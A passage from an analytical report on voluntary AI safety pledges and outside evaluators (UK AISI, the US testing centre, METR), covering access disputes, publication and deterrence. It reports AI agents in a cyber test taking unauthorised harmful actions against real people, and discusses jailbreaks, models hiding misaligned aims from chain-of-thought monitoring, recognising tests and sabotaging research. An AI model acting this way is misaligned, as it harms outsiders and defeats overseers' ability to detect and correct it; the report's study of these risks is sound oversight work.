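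Publicity probably affected what the companies disclosed, but it is hard to say how much. Google had promised a system card before Fortune's first article appeared, so the card might have come at the same time anyway. The evidence that publicity mattered is stronger for the names of Google's outside testers. Google had left them out of its documents for months, then gave them to a reporter who was about to publish the parliamentarians' letter. There is no sign that publicity affected what xAI disclosed, and OpenAI never changed its position on GPT-4.1.

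None of the three companies is publicly known to have lost a significant customer, contract or investor over these releases, and nobody could fine them. Peter Kyle had said while campaigning in 2024 that he would require leading developers to share their safety tests, but in early 2025, when he was technology secretary, the British government reportedly delayed its AI legislation. The penalty F was therefore close to zero, so even near-certain detection did little to deter the companies. A three-week head start in a race between frontier models could easily outweigh some bad press.

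Some consequences of breaking a pledge may be slow or hard to see. A researcher who turns down a job at xAI seldom announces it, and anybody who stopped using Grok that July may have been reacting to the antisemitic posts. Bankston and PauseAI both cited the lapses as evidence that governments should replace voluntary pledges with law. If legislators agree, the law will eventually burden companies that kept their promises as well as those that broke them, so the prospect does little to deter any single company.

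The larger difficulty is that Wang and colleagues scored only signatories, and only once, so there is no way to tell from their scores whether these companies would have tested and reported just as much without signing. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74 percent and the other ten companies 41 percent. But members may have been more careful to begin with, and membership itself helped to earn points for sharing information. The first seven signatories also outscored those that joined two months later, which Wang and colleagues attribute to business practices that already suited the promises.

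The three releases have the opposite problem, because they are known for having gone wrong. In February 2025, OpenAI also published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, which caused much less uproar, and other delays may have gone unrecorded. King and Lenox could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care because a federal database covered both. A comparable study of AI pledges would need the date and content of every safety report from signatories and non-signatories, starting before July 2023. It would still measure what companies published rather than how carefully they tested.

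## The UK AI Security Institute

In November 2023, between the White House pledges and the Seoul commitments, the British government under Rishi Sunak created the AI Safety Institute, a body that could test frontier models itself. At the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park around the same time, governments and leading developers agreed on testing, and the developers promised the institute early access to their models. The promise was voluntary, and the institute has depended on the developers' goodwill ever since. The institute became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on 14 February 2025, according to a note in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

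### Money, staff and powers

UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The research budget in DSIT's 2025–26 annual report lists £240 million for the institute over the four years from April 2026, an average of £60 million a year (DSIT, 2026). The institute has more than 100 technical staff. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

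The UK AI Security Institute is still small compared with INPO, the American nuclear inspectorate, although AI changes far faster than reactors do. It also pays less than private companies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*), but it has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The institute cannot require a developer to hand over a model, delay a release or pay a fine, and Parliament would have to pass a law to change that. The government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* set out a plan for it to build up evidence about the most advanced AI, so that progress would not surprise ministers and they would have a sound basis for policy. The institute has kept to that role. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that the institute does not seek to impose requirements on developers, although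 the practices it recommends could later inform formal standards.

The institute gained access to models slowly. Developers faced no visible consequences for the reported delays after Bletchley, and neither did Google for sharing Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release. Access later improved, and by July 2026 DSIT was reporting agreements with the major frontier developers.

### How a pre-deployment test works

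A test starts with an access agreement between the institute and the developer. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed one, according to an article by Marta Granados Hernández for the think tank CEPA.

The developer then provides the model before release, sometimes in a version that customers will never get. Commercial models have filters that block dangerous requests, and according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), developers trust the institute to switch some of these filters off. This lets testers measure what the model can do, as well as how hard a malicious user would have to work to get at those abilities when the filters are on. A sensible release decision needs both measurements, because a very capable model with strong filters may be safer to sell than a weaker one that anybody can misuse.

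UK AISI has built tests for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, the ability to act autonomously, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society. In a typical cyber test, an AI agent (a model that works through a task on its own over many steps) gets a simulated computer network and a goal, such as finding protected data. Testers repeat the task many times because a model may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. One exercise in July 2026 involved 122 attempts, using seven models and two simulated networks.

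The institute tells the developer about dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, and shares remedies for particular risks, but other people learn much less. The developer decides what to fix and when to launch.

| Audience | What it learns |
|---|---|
| The developer | The particular faults, how the testers exploited them, and possible remedies |
| The British government, the US government and national security partners | Research findings relevant to national security and policy |
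| Other evaluators | Methods, and Inspect, the institute's free software for running tests |
| The public | Combined results for many models, and occasional reports on a single one |

The institute's main public document is the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, which covers more than 30 models tested over two years. The trade association techUK explains in *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that the report combines results to illustrate broad trends. Readers can learn that some companies protect their models better than others, but combined results are little use to a customer choosing between two products.

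Some of this secrecy is sensible, because a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers at least as much as customers. But the institute could routinely publish when it received each model, how long it had to test it, and whether the developer fixed the serious faults, without revealing how any attack worked.

A test shortly before release also comes too late for some dangers. UK AISI warned in October 2026 that risks were emerging earlier, while developers were still building their models.

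### Faults that developers fixed

The clearest evidence that the institute changes what companies do comes from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Granados Hernández reports that UK AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed all of them before release. No result of the 2023 and 2024 pledges is as concrete. Her article says the vulnerabilities would have allowed users to develop such weapons, which is probably too strong, since someone who gets past a filter still has to do most of the work of making a weapon.

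The government gives vaguer figures for the institute's overall record. DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite the same annual report for the claim that pre-release tests found dozens of vulnerabilities. The government had already said in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (2025) that the institute was helping companies find and fix vulnerabilities before their systems were widely used.

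A count of vulnerabilities is a poor measure of impact. It depends on whether testers record a weakness as one vulnerability or several, and it can rise because testers improved or because models got worse. The share of serious vulnerabilities that developers fixed before launch would be more informative.

A system can also still have undiscovered faults after its known ones are fixed. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (December 2025) reported the institute's findings that safeguards had improved but testers could still get past those of every system they had tried.

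It is harder to tell what would have happened without the institute. OpenAI also tests its own models and might have found some of the same faults. But a government institute can draw on national security information that no company has, which should help most in testing for risks from weapons and cyberattacks. Government-funded testing also makes it cheaper for a company to be careful. In the repeated game, this reduces T − R, the gain from cutting corners, so the institute may encourage cooperation a little even if nobody punishes defectors.

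### Why a fix is not a penalty

UK AISI describes itself as an independent technical partner to developers. A company that sends it a badly protected model gets back a list of faults, fixes them and launches the model. The model is safer, which is what matters most to the public, but customers, investors and rivals don't find out how bad it was originally, so the company's reputation doesn't suffer.

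For an evaluator like this one, the detection probability q is roughly the product of three probabilities: that the institute gets the model in time, that its tests reveal the careless work, and that the finding reaches somebody able to penalize the company. To use invented numbers, if these are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, q is about 0.07, far below the 0.25 that sustained cooperation in the first numerical example. Raising the last probability to 0.5 brings q to 0.36. Better tests could not achieve this, because even with perfect access and perfect tests, q would be only 0.1 if nine findings in ten stayed private.

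The last probability is above zero because governments hear about the institute's research and can withhold contracts or pass laws. But the British government has had no AI law under which to punish a developer for a bad result. INPO also keeps its grades private, but it has the backing of an insurer and a federal regulator, which UK AISI lacks.

The institute does sometimes write publicly about a named model. When Anthropic decided in 2026 that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for general release, UK AISI was the only body outside the United States with access to judge its safety. Within a week it published a warning that the model could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. This was hardly a criticism of Anthropic, since it supported the company's decision not to release the model generally. In October 2026, UK AISI (2026) published an analysis of how failures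 in a later Anthropic model, Mythos 5, had contributed to an accident in the institute's own tests. That came closer to criticism, but it still concerned the model's behaviour. PauseAI had accused a developer of breaking a promise over Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the institute made no such accusation in either case.

UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill, which gives it a reason to go easy on them. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, it has no fee to lose, but a developer it embarrasses can withhold its next model. Outsiders can't tell whether this has ever led the institute to soften a finding.

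### The access dispute of 2026

In September 2026 the institute lost access to some new models under pressure from the US government. The trouble began in June, when the US temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreigners from using them, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). The US Commerce Department was concerned that users could bypass the models' guardrails. The government later restored access, but the episode showed that it could cut foreigners off without warning.

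On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and made it available only to approved American organisations. According to Jones (2026), it was the first model the company had released without submitting it to UK AISI. The American non-profit METR did assess it before release (METR, 2026). The same week, UK AISI tested OpenAI's new Astra model, which OpenAI puts in its "critical" category for cybersecurity capability.

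The UK Cabinet Office responded mildly, saying that the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible.

Three more models followed on 22 September: Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI. On the same day the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met Donald Trump in New York and told the United Nations that Britain would work towards standards for the most capable AI systems.

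Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Politico's sources were a senior official and a person familiar with the matter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), and a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, treated the news as the institute's second setback in a month, after Mythos 5.1.

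The senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it had followed this policy with every new frontier model. This fits Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5.1 but is harder to reconcile with Astra, which UK AISI had tested three weeks earlier. Either the American agencies had already finished with Astra, or the policy was newer or looser than the official suggested.

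On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story and 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed the decision. American developers could again give the institute early access without defying their government, according to Reuters in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal did not require them to share their models.

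So the institute needs the consent of both the developer and the developer's government. A British law could get developers to consent by barring untested models from the British market. But if the US government forbade an American company to submit a model for testing, British law could not make the company disobey, and Britain would have to choose between admitting the model untested and doing without it.

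The dispute also made a refusal harder to interpret. Before September, a developer that kept a model from UK AISI was breaking with its own usual practice, and people could reasonably think less of it. After the White House's request, a company with something to hide would have behaved exactly like one doing as its government asked. If customers or ministers had punished every refusal, they would have risked punishing an honest company, but excusing every refusal would have left nothing to deter a dishonest one. This is the false-alarm problem from the repeated game, which can arise even when no developer has done anything wrong.

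How much testing the institute lost depends on the model. Once a company puts a model on general sale, the institute can test it like any other customer, but it gets no time before release and no version with the filters switched off. It can't do this with a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1. The institute needs no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download. UK AISI found that recent ones matched the cyber abilities of closed models that were four to seven months older. It can therefore expect to study similar abilities eventually, but several months too late to affect the closed model's release.

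Opinions differ on how secure the institute's position is. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, calls its partnership with the US government "very robust" in the CEPA article, which does not mention the dispute. The quick reversal gives that view some support. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted. They want it to do more work that doesn't depend on such access, such as helping British testing firms develop and researching ways to verify what AI systems have done. Both proposals are reasonable, but neither is a way to find out whether a new model is safe to release.

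### The institute's own accident

An evaluator also has a reputation to protect, especially if it asks companies for their most dangerous models with the filters off. In late July 2026, AI agents in one of UK AISI's cyber tests took harmful, unauthorised actions against real people and organisations outside the test.

In August the institute published a fairly self-critical account. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and had been too slow to reconsider this as models became more capable. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so its general security systems raised the alarm only on the fourth day. It had also set the task up wrongly in some runs. The institute stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and notified the affected parties it had identified. It said it had found no evidence of real-world harm and that it intended to have METR carry out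 an independent review.

UK AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around 1 October, after tightening its control of internet access, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs tests. The disclosure therefore interrupted some of its most important work for about two months.

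This is better conduct than the late and thin safety reports of 2025, although the comparison makes the institute look slightly better than it deserves. Silence would have been risky because some of the people affected could have gone public themselves, and a government body loses no customers by admitting a mistake. The institute also decided for itself when it was safe to resume. Its October analysis of what went wrong in Mythos 5 is also weakened by a conflict of interest, because an evaluator that has had an accident has a reason to put part of the blame on the model. Anthropic, which has the opposite interest, did its own analysis, and METR's review could be more persuasive than either.

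The pause also overlapped with the access dispute. The institute was not running its highest-risk cyber tests when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model built partly for cybersecurity, so even full access might have produced only a partial evaluation. The official who explained the American request did not mention the accident, and there is no public evidence that it influenced the decision. But a developer or government that wants to keep a model from British testers can now cite the accident, and the institute's security record will matter as much as its technical skill when it next asks for access.

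### The international network

UK AISI belongs to a group of similar bodies that started in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The group is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Its members come from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Granados Hernández reports that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes.

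The network's members mainly work on testing methods. They met in Seoul in July 2026 to compare tools and discuss the difficulties of testing AI agents, and completed their first guidance on good practice. Several national institutes already use Inspect, the British software. Common methods would make it easier for one country to trust another's results, and could spare developers overlapping national tests, which Granados Hernández sees as a danger. But the network has no models of its own to test, and its members do not automatically share the ones they have. The White House asked American companies to keep their new models from British testers even though Britain and the United States were both members at the time.

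## The US government's testing centre

Most frontier developers are American, so the US government's testers should have the easiest access to new models. They work at a small centre in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurements and technical standards. The centre's difficulties come from its own government. Between April and June 2026, the Trump administration removed the centre's director, stopped its reports on leading models, and took two American models off the market with little regard for its findings.

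### Three names and a long list of duties

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), its job was to understand and define the risks of AI and give guidance on reducing them. Developers took part voluntarily, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to share information with it. The institute also published results on American models in this period. NIST's list of the centre's publications includes a pre-deployment test that the institute ran jointly with its British counterpart.

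In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The centre still had to test for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but it also became the industry's main point of contact in government. It was told to look for hidden flaws in adversaries' systems and to protect American technology from burdensome foreign regulation. This makes it partly an advocate for the companies it tests. The American Petroleum Institute combined similar roles for oil companies, and its safety standards grew weaker.

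The centre's third name came from an order Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, which made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Within two weeks the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its current mandate, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is almost word for word the 2025 mandate, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre still depends on voluntary agreements and leads only unclassified tests.

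It has also become harder to find out which companies have such agreements. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that testing was continuing, so the agreements had probably not lapsed. But an agreement works like a pledge only when it is public, because a company can withdraw without embarrassment if outsiders don't know it had signed.

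### Ten million dollars and no permanent head

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. Transformer puts this year's funding at about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. By that count, the British institute has almost six times as much money, and it also has more than three times the staff. By either count, the US, home to the leading AI companies, spends far less on testing their models than its nuclear operators spend on inspecting one another, which was already $99 million a year in 2010.

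Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as some of the strongest in Washington, but its leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, as director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Having worked at a leading developer was evidently not disqualifying in itself, since Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety in July. It is still fair to question whether somebody should test a former employer's models.

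Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, and in November the Associated Press found that the centre still had no permanent head. The next director will know that the White House can dismiss someone in their first week, and so will have a reason to avoid findings that the administration would dislike, much as Gujarat's auditors avoided findings that would annoy the factories. Here, though, the pressure comes from the government, and it could favour a company with friends in the White House or harm one without them.

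### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by the news site The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. All these sources were anonymous. The White House seems to have been involved before the October plan, since Reuters reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

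Critics told the Associated Press that the arrangement could politicise decisions about issues such as bioweapons, and that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others argued that a place near the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that the reason for the move was poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

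Recent events lend some support to both sides. The White House had already removed Burns when the centre formally answered only to the Commerce Department, so that distance gave little protection. The centre also had little influence over June's most important decisions, and better access to the president's advisers might have helped. But nothing suggests that the extra money has arrived. One bill in the House of Representatives would raise the centre's funding to $20 million, the most a House spending ceiling currently allows, and write its duties into law, making it harder for any administration to sideline. An informal reporting line offers no such protection and leaves no public record of what the White House has asked for.

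For reputation, the effect on publication matters more than either argument, because customers, investors and rival companies learn of a finding only if the president's advisers let the centre publish it. The government may still act on a finding that reaches those advisers quickly.

### Reports on Chinese models

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models (relayed in Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*).

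Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross on 26 June to ask them to let the centre publish as much of its research as possible, though the Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt to August. On 13 August Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked Lutnick to justify the halt, the removal of the web page on testing agreements and the loss of two directors.

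The centre still publishes research, so the Associated Press's further claim that it had stopped is an overstatement. Since June it has issued guidance on handling AI incidents, a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with dangerous tasks, and assessments of three Chinese models (GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3). NIST's list includes no comparable assessment of an American model from the same period.

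The emphasis on Chinese models began well before the halt.

| Published | Chinese model | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Behind four American models on almost every test |
| Late 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind the American leaders |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the frontier |
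| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Well behind the best American models at cyberattacks; safeguards did not stop it attempting them |

These reports show how useful the centre can be when it is free to publish. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was roughly level with two American models then about two months old. The centre's evaluation, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), found it closer to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 79. On PortBench, a programming test the centre built and kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60. The centre chose its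 tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

A customer could act on this assessment, which exposes an exaggerated claim and names the company that made it. The centre published it quickly, on 1 May, after running the tests in April. The Kimi K3 assessment was also quick, appearing a week after the model's launch and four days before the planned release of its weights.

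The government has an obvious interest in the results. MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes Lutnick presenting the first DeepSeek evaluation as clear evidence of American dominance. But the reports are less one-sided than his summary. The centre found that V4 Pro cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as potentially harder to hijack than other Chinese open-weight models. The individual findings seem trustworthy enough, but the centre's choice of which models to report on is biased.

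American models appear in the reports mainly for comparison. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the strongest American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The report therefore shows that the American models would be more dangerous than Kimi K3 if their safeguards failed, and that Kimi K3's safeguards did fail, but it doesn't show how well the American safeguards work. The GLM-5.2 assessment is slightly more helpful on this point, since it found that American models blocked more sensitive biological questions than the Chinese model did.

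The centre has defensible reasons for treating the two countries' models differently. It can test an open-weight model without permission and has no relationship with the developer to protect, whereas American companies might stop sharing unreleased models if it embarrassed them. But the joint report from the institute's early days shows that a government tester can publish results and still get voluntary access, at least when the results are not too damaging.

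Selective publication can still affect the reputations of the companies it covers. Z.ai and Moonshot AI, the makers of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, now have public records of weak safeguards, and cautious customers can choose other developers. So far there is no sign that either company has lost business or changed its safeguards as a result.

Testing American models without publishing the results does very little to reward careful developers. Suppose customers believe that one in five American models has poor safeguards, but don't know which. If the centre tests them all and publishes nothing, customers will still believe this, and the careful companies will gain no advantage over the careless one. If the centre usually published good results, customers could treat a missing result as a bad sign, but they can infer nothing when results are missing for every American company. Publishing only the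 failures of Chinese models may even weaken American companies' incentive to be careful, because it makes them all look better by comparison, including the careless ones.

The centre's coverage of the Chinese models also has gaps. The administration told the centre in its AI Action Plan to examine whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor answers, but Khanna's letter cites reports that the centre has dropped such results from its latest evaluations.

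### The release limits of June 2026

The government can also punish a developer without involving the public. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company could not check its users' nationalities quickly enough to comply, so it switched both models off for all customers, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*.

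Five senators wrote in a letter of 3 August that Anthropic and the department had negotiated in private for eighteen days (U.S. Senate, 2026). On 26 June, they wrote, the department let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that both models were about to return.

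OpenAI limited public access to its new model, GPT-5.6, on 26 June after talks with the administration, which later approved it. OpenAI's restraint was formally voluntary, whereas Anthropic was under a legal order. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose its newest products overnight, which would have made a request from the administration hard to refuse.

The limits gave officials time to assess the models before most people could use them. They also showed that the US government can stop a release, which UK AISI cannot do and which nobody could do under the pledges of 2023 and 2024. It is unclear whether the models became safer. The senators wrote that the Commerce Department had cited an undisclosed national security concern, which later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting past a model's safeguards). They asked what standards the government applied, whether companies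 could appeal, and what changes it had demanded to any model. None of this was public when they wrote, nearly five weeks after the order ended.

According to Transformer, the centre appears to have tested one of the Anthropic models days before the shutdown, and Fall received a briefing on what the model could do. But the decision came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and the test results seem to have had little effect on it.

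A penalty on this scale encourages safety work only if careful companies are less likely to suffer it. Suppose the government suspends a careless company's model with probability q and a careful company's with probability f, and that a suspension causes a loss of F. Cutting corners then adds (q − f)F to a company's expected losses. In the first numerical example, defecting brought an immediate gain of 2. If F is 20, q is 0.5 and f is 0.05, the added loss is 9, which outweighs that gain. If f is instead 0.45, the added loss is only 1, and the company does better by cutting corners even though suspensions are common and damaging.

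A jailbreak does little to distinguish the two kinds of company, because UK AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. A government that looks hard enough will therefore find grounds for suspending almost any model. The senators asked how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. Without published criteria, developers cannot know which precautions would protect them from suspension, and some may decide that good relations with the White House would protect them better than another month of testing.

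Customers could see the shutdown but could not tell whether Anthropic had been careless, unlucky or out of favour. The senators feared that such sudden restrictions would push buyers towards Chinese models, and noted that shares in one Chinese lab on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the order. They did not name the lab or rule out other causes of the rise. If they were right, some of the business Anthropic lost went to developers whose safeguards the centre would soon find inadequate.

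### Tests without an audience

Developers can publish an evaluator's private findings. Transformer points out that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by the American centre. It takes this as a sign that the British testers have done better work. But the centre may have found the same faults and reported them privately, or found others that the companies chose to leave out. Because the centre has not published its findings, outsiders cannot judge how good its tests are, and it is harder to persuade Congress to fund more of them.

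Government testing may become even more secret. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, calls for a voluntary review of frontier models before release. It also directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. According to Budd's letter, the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. A company might therefore not see the government's assessment of its own model, whereas UK AISI at least tells developers what it finds.

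Some of this secrecy is justified, since a precise account of how a model breaks into networks would help attackers. Budd accepted the security concerns but still wanted the centre to publish what it safely could. Confidential tests can also make a model safer for everyone, if the centre privately reports a flaw in its safeguards and the developer fixes it. But Google cannot learn from such a test whether OpenAI has kept its promises, so it has no more reason than before to keep its own. A bank choosing between the two companies' models also cannot use the results to favour the more careful company.

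## METR and evaluators working inside the companies

METR is an American non-profit that studies whether companies are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has no legal powers, but it regularly publishes assessments of named American developers, which the British and US government testers rarely do. It started as ARC Evals, a project of the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023, according to METR's list of announcements. Since then it has moved from limited tests under confidentiality agreements to working on site at Anthropic.

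### An evaluator that denied being an auditor

In METR's early years, some people believed that it officially oversaw all the leading developers and would warn the public if it saw anything alarming. In 2024, METR explained that it had not audited anything and did not claim to provide meaningful oversight or accountability. It had run its early tests under non-disclosure agreements and without the access that a proper evaluation needs. METR also worried about making companies look safer than anyone had shown them to be.

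A mistaken belief of this kind makes the public trust the companies more, but it doesn't strengthen deterrence. The companies know how little they have shown the evaluator, so they have no more reason to fear detection than before.

People at METR thought developers' reluctance to share access and information limited outside checks more than METR's own lack of staff or expertise did. One of the options they mentioned that required less work was placing a METR employee inside a company to observe how it worked.

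### The pilot review of 2025

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little "sabotage risk". This is the risk that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for instance by hiding flaws in code or corrupting the training data of its successors. Anthropic asked METR to comment on the argument publicly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes in unusual detail how such a review works.

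The review began on 20 August 2025 and METR published it on 28 October. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by its own stress-testing team, samples from earlier behavioural tests of the models, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of its danger thresholds for autonomy. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. For example, METR asked whether anyone had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability, and whether anyone had seen the model deliberately do badly in a test. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers.

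METR wanted to compare the answers with what employees believed, so it asked to interview people who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By publication, METR had managed to interview only one employee, whose account did not differ substantially from the company's.

METR then asked for more detail on five points, and one of these requests led Anthropic to find a mistake. Companies monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out, which would make its reasoning a poor guide to what it will do. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that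 the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The check still depended mostly on Anthropic's honesty. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and a single interview does little to test a company's answers. A review that relies this heavily on information from the company would rank near the bottom of the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues later proposed.

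METR disagreed with Anthropic on several points. It thought Opus 4 could have misaligned aims that it acted on almost by instinct, without writing them down. It also thought Anthropic had been too quick to rule out that the model might recognise tests and behave better because of them. Anthropic had not explained how hard it would be for a model to sabotage safety research or poison training data inside the company. METR still agreed that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much damage.

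The terms of publication were fairly generous. Anthropic marked each redaction in the public report and asked METR to judge them. METR found them small and justified, since the missing details would have helped competitors or people seeking to misuse the models. Anthropic could also check METR's review for confidential information before publication, and Anthropic made no changes.

But readers saw only METR's opinion of the final draft. An earlier version of the review had listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems. The published version listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones, some of them new, because Anthropic had fixed many of the earlier problems. The fixes improved the report, but the process also allowed a company to submit a sloppy draft, let METR correct it, and publish the result with most of the criticism gone.

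### The reviews of 2026

METR changed this practice the following year. In March, METR (2026) published separate reviews of the version it first received of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and of a revised version, and recommended the first review to readers. In May, METR (2026) did the same for Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. A company can still revise a weak argument after sending it to METR, but the public can now see that the original was weak.

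In all four of the reviews below, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

| Published | Subject | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | The models might hide misaligned aims without writing anything suspicious |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | The model might recognise tests, and Anthropic's tests had missed some minor misbehaviour |
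| May 2026 | Automated research, from Anthropic's February risk report | The evidence in the report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| November 2026 | Automated research, from Anthropic's August risk report | The models may already have crossed an early-warning threshold |

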